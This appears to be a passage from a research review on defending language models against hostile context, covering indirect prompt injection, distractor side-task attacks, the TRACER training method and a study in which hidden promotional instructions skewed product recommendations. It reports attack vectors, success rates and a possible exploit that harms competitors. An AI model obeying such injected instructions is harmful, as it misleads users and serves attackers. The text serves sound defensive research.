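The measured benefit also depends on who rates the answers. For Gemma-2-2B, at a fixed proportion of bad text, GPT-4o's ratings imply that steering raised response quality by about 18 points, while human ratings of 100 samples imply about 8. The humans rated the undefended answers as much cleaner than GPT-4o did, so the scores in the table may overstate the improvement.

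### Hidden instructions and injected side-tasks

Hostile context can contain instructions as well as false claims. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a tool's output or another document that the model will read. Ignoring these instructions need not lower accuracy on clean inputs, because they are not evidence about the user's question. The model still has to use any evidence in the same document, so a defence that teaches it to disregard whole documents would lower accuracy.

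Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied hostile text that draws a model into an unrelated task, such as a puzzle. They trained four open reasoning models on about 5,100 examples in which the right response ignored the side-task, and then on 1,500 pairs of good and distracted responses. SecAlign, another defence against hidden instructions, also uses preference training. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with noisy accuracy averaged over three kinds of side-task:

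| Test | Clean, before → after | Under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 84.0% → 82.1% | 4.5% → 57.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4% → 93.2% | 28.3% → 76.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0% → 85.6% | 37.1% → 46.8% |
| BFCL (using tools) | 55.6% → 53.4% | 31.5% → 51.1% |
| JudgeLM (comparing answers) | 71.2% → 69.2% | 5.8% → 57.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points on four of the five tests, while accuracy under attack rose by 10 to 53 points on all five. The training raises overall accuracy if attacks appear in more than about 3% of inputs on the knowledge test, or 10% on the tool test. Attacks may be rarer than that in ordinary use, but a developer may still want the training if they consider a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake.

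Nearly all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. With preference training but no supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 4.9% on the knowledge test under attack. The loss on clean inputs was small, whereas in NoisyBench supervised fine-tuning lowered every noisy score of the two Qwen models. Other models wrote the target answers in both studies. Zhang and colleagues filtered theirs heavily for correctness and relevance, which may have helped.

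Clean accuracy on the tool test fell by 1 to 4 points in all four models, perhaps because the training data covered instructions, programming and mathematics but not tools. Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept its clean accuracy on the knowledge test but used about 10,800 tokens per question instead of 2,200, a fivefold increase in computation that accuracy scores don't show.

### A defence that appears to raise clean accuracy

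*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) reports a defence that improved both clean and noisy results. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model solves a problem, then receives hostile text, for example in a tool's output, and answers again. The attack success rate is the share of initially right answers that the attack makes wrong.

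For attacks through tool outputs, training lowered this rate from 59.4% to 15.0%. Accuracy after the attack rose from 24.5% to 75.5%, and accuracy on the problem alone rose from 64.0% to 77.5%.

The clean gain is hard to interpret because the model started with low accuracy. Before training, it got 36% of the problems wrong, which left much room for improvement, and the training rewarded correct answers to the type of problem used in the test. Practice at arithmetic could therefore have raised clean accuracy even if learning to resist attacks lowered it. Mishra and colleagues did not report a control trained on the same problems without attacks.

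The starting point may also be unusually low. In the experiment with retrieved documents, the same untrained model solved 151 problems before the attack. If that test also had 200 problems, the model's clean accuracy was 75.5%, and the final score of 77.5% would be only 2 points higher. The two experiments may have used different instructions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

TRACER's reward does address the conflict in the two-by-two example. Its five parts reward a right answer, valid steps, keeping sound statements from the first solution, responding properly to evidence, and brevity. The evidence part rewards the model for keeping a right answer when the evidence against it is invalid and for correcting a wrong answer when the evidence is valid. It penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one and, more mildly, failing to correct a mistake. A model that refused all context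 would therefore not earn the full reward. To calculate the reward, the developer must know which evidence is valid. This is easy for constructed examples and harder for real documents.

The method also includes a form of consistency training, which trains the model to keep its reasoning after an attack close to its reasoning before the attack. This training applies only if the first answer was right and the new evidence is invalid, so it doesn't teach the model to repeat its mistakes. With retrieved documents, rewarding right answers alone lowered attack success from 65.5% to 21.3%. The full reward lowered it to 13.8%, and adding consistency training lowered it to 6.1%.

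Mishra and colleagues put useful information and a hostile instruction in the same document or message to test whether the model still used good evidence. With the useful evidence alone, the trained model scored 81% to 83%. Adding the hostile instruction flipped 14% to 18% of its right answers, compared with 46% to 58% for the untrained model. But models trained this way on retrieved documents already solved 78% to 82% of the problems with no evidence, so the test can't measure how well the model uses evidence it needs, as with a question about a company's accounts.

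Training against one source of hostile text did not fully protect against others. A model trained on retrieved documents resisted attacks in those documents well, but attacks through tool outputs succeeded 25.7% of the time. Attacks on the model trained on tool outputs succeeded between 15.0% and 20.2% of the time across all four sources tested. Attacks designed with the defence in mind succeeded 23.8% of the time against the model trained on retrieved documents, compared with 70.0% against the untrained model.

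### When a model overreacts to an attack

A model can refuse to obey a hidden instruction and still let it change the answer. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four documents concerned one lesser-known product, and in the attack condition, one of those four contained a hidden instruction to promote it. GPT-4o-mini became more likely to place the product in its top two, which it did in 40% of trials instead of 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less likely to do so:

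| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden instruction | 54% | 26% |
| Affected document replaced with another brand's | 28% | 8% |
| Hidden instruction, no defence | 8% | 8% |
| Warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about hidden instructions | 20% | 6% |
| The same warning plus a list of product criteria | 34% | 6% |
| List of product criteria only | 36% | 22% |
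| Verdict on each document before the recommendation | 4% | 0% |

No recommendation is objectively right here, so these figures measure whether the attack changes the result, not accuracy. If Opus had only disregarded the affected document, its rate should have stayed near 28%. It fell to 8%, so the instruction apparently also counted against the three unaltered documents. Sonnet's rate was the same whether the document was replaced or contained the instruction. An attacker could exploit Opus's reaction to harm a competitor by planting instructions that appear to promote it.

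Recognising the instruction did not prevent the effect. Opus detected the hidden instruction in all 50 trials when the prompt required a verdict on every document. It wrote that it would judge the products on their merits in 96% of trials, but it recommended the product in only 4% of trials.

None of the prompts brought either Claude model back to its clean rate. The best one contained no warning and told the model to judge noise cancelling, battery life, codec, water resistance and price. But with 50 trials per condition, Sonnet fell two recommendations short with this prompt, and Opus's 18-point shortfall has a margin of error of about 19 points. The criteria may therefore work better than Paeng's conclusion suggests.

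A prompt can also change the recommendations when no attack is present. Asking Opus to reason step by step raised its clean rate from 54% to 72%, so the fall to 4% with the verdict prompt is probably larger than the table implies. The list of criteria could also raise or lower the clean rate. Without the clean rate with that list, we can't tell from the 36% how much of the attack's effect remains.
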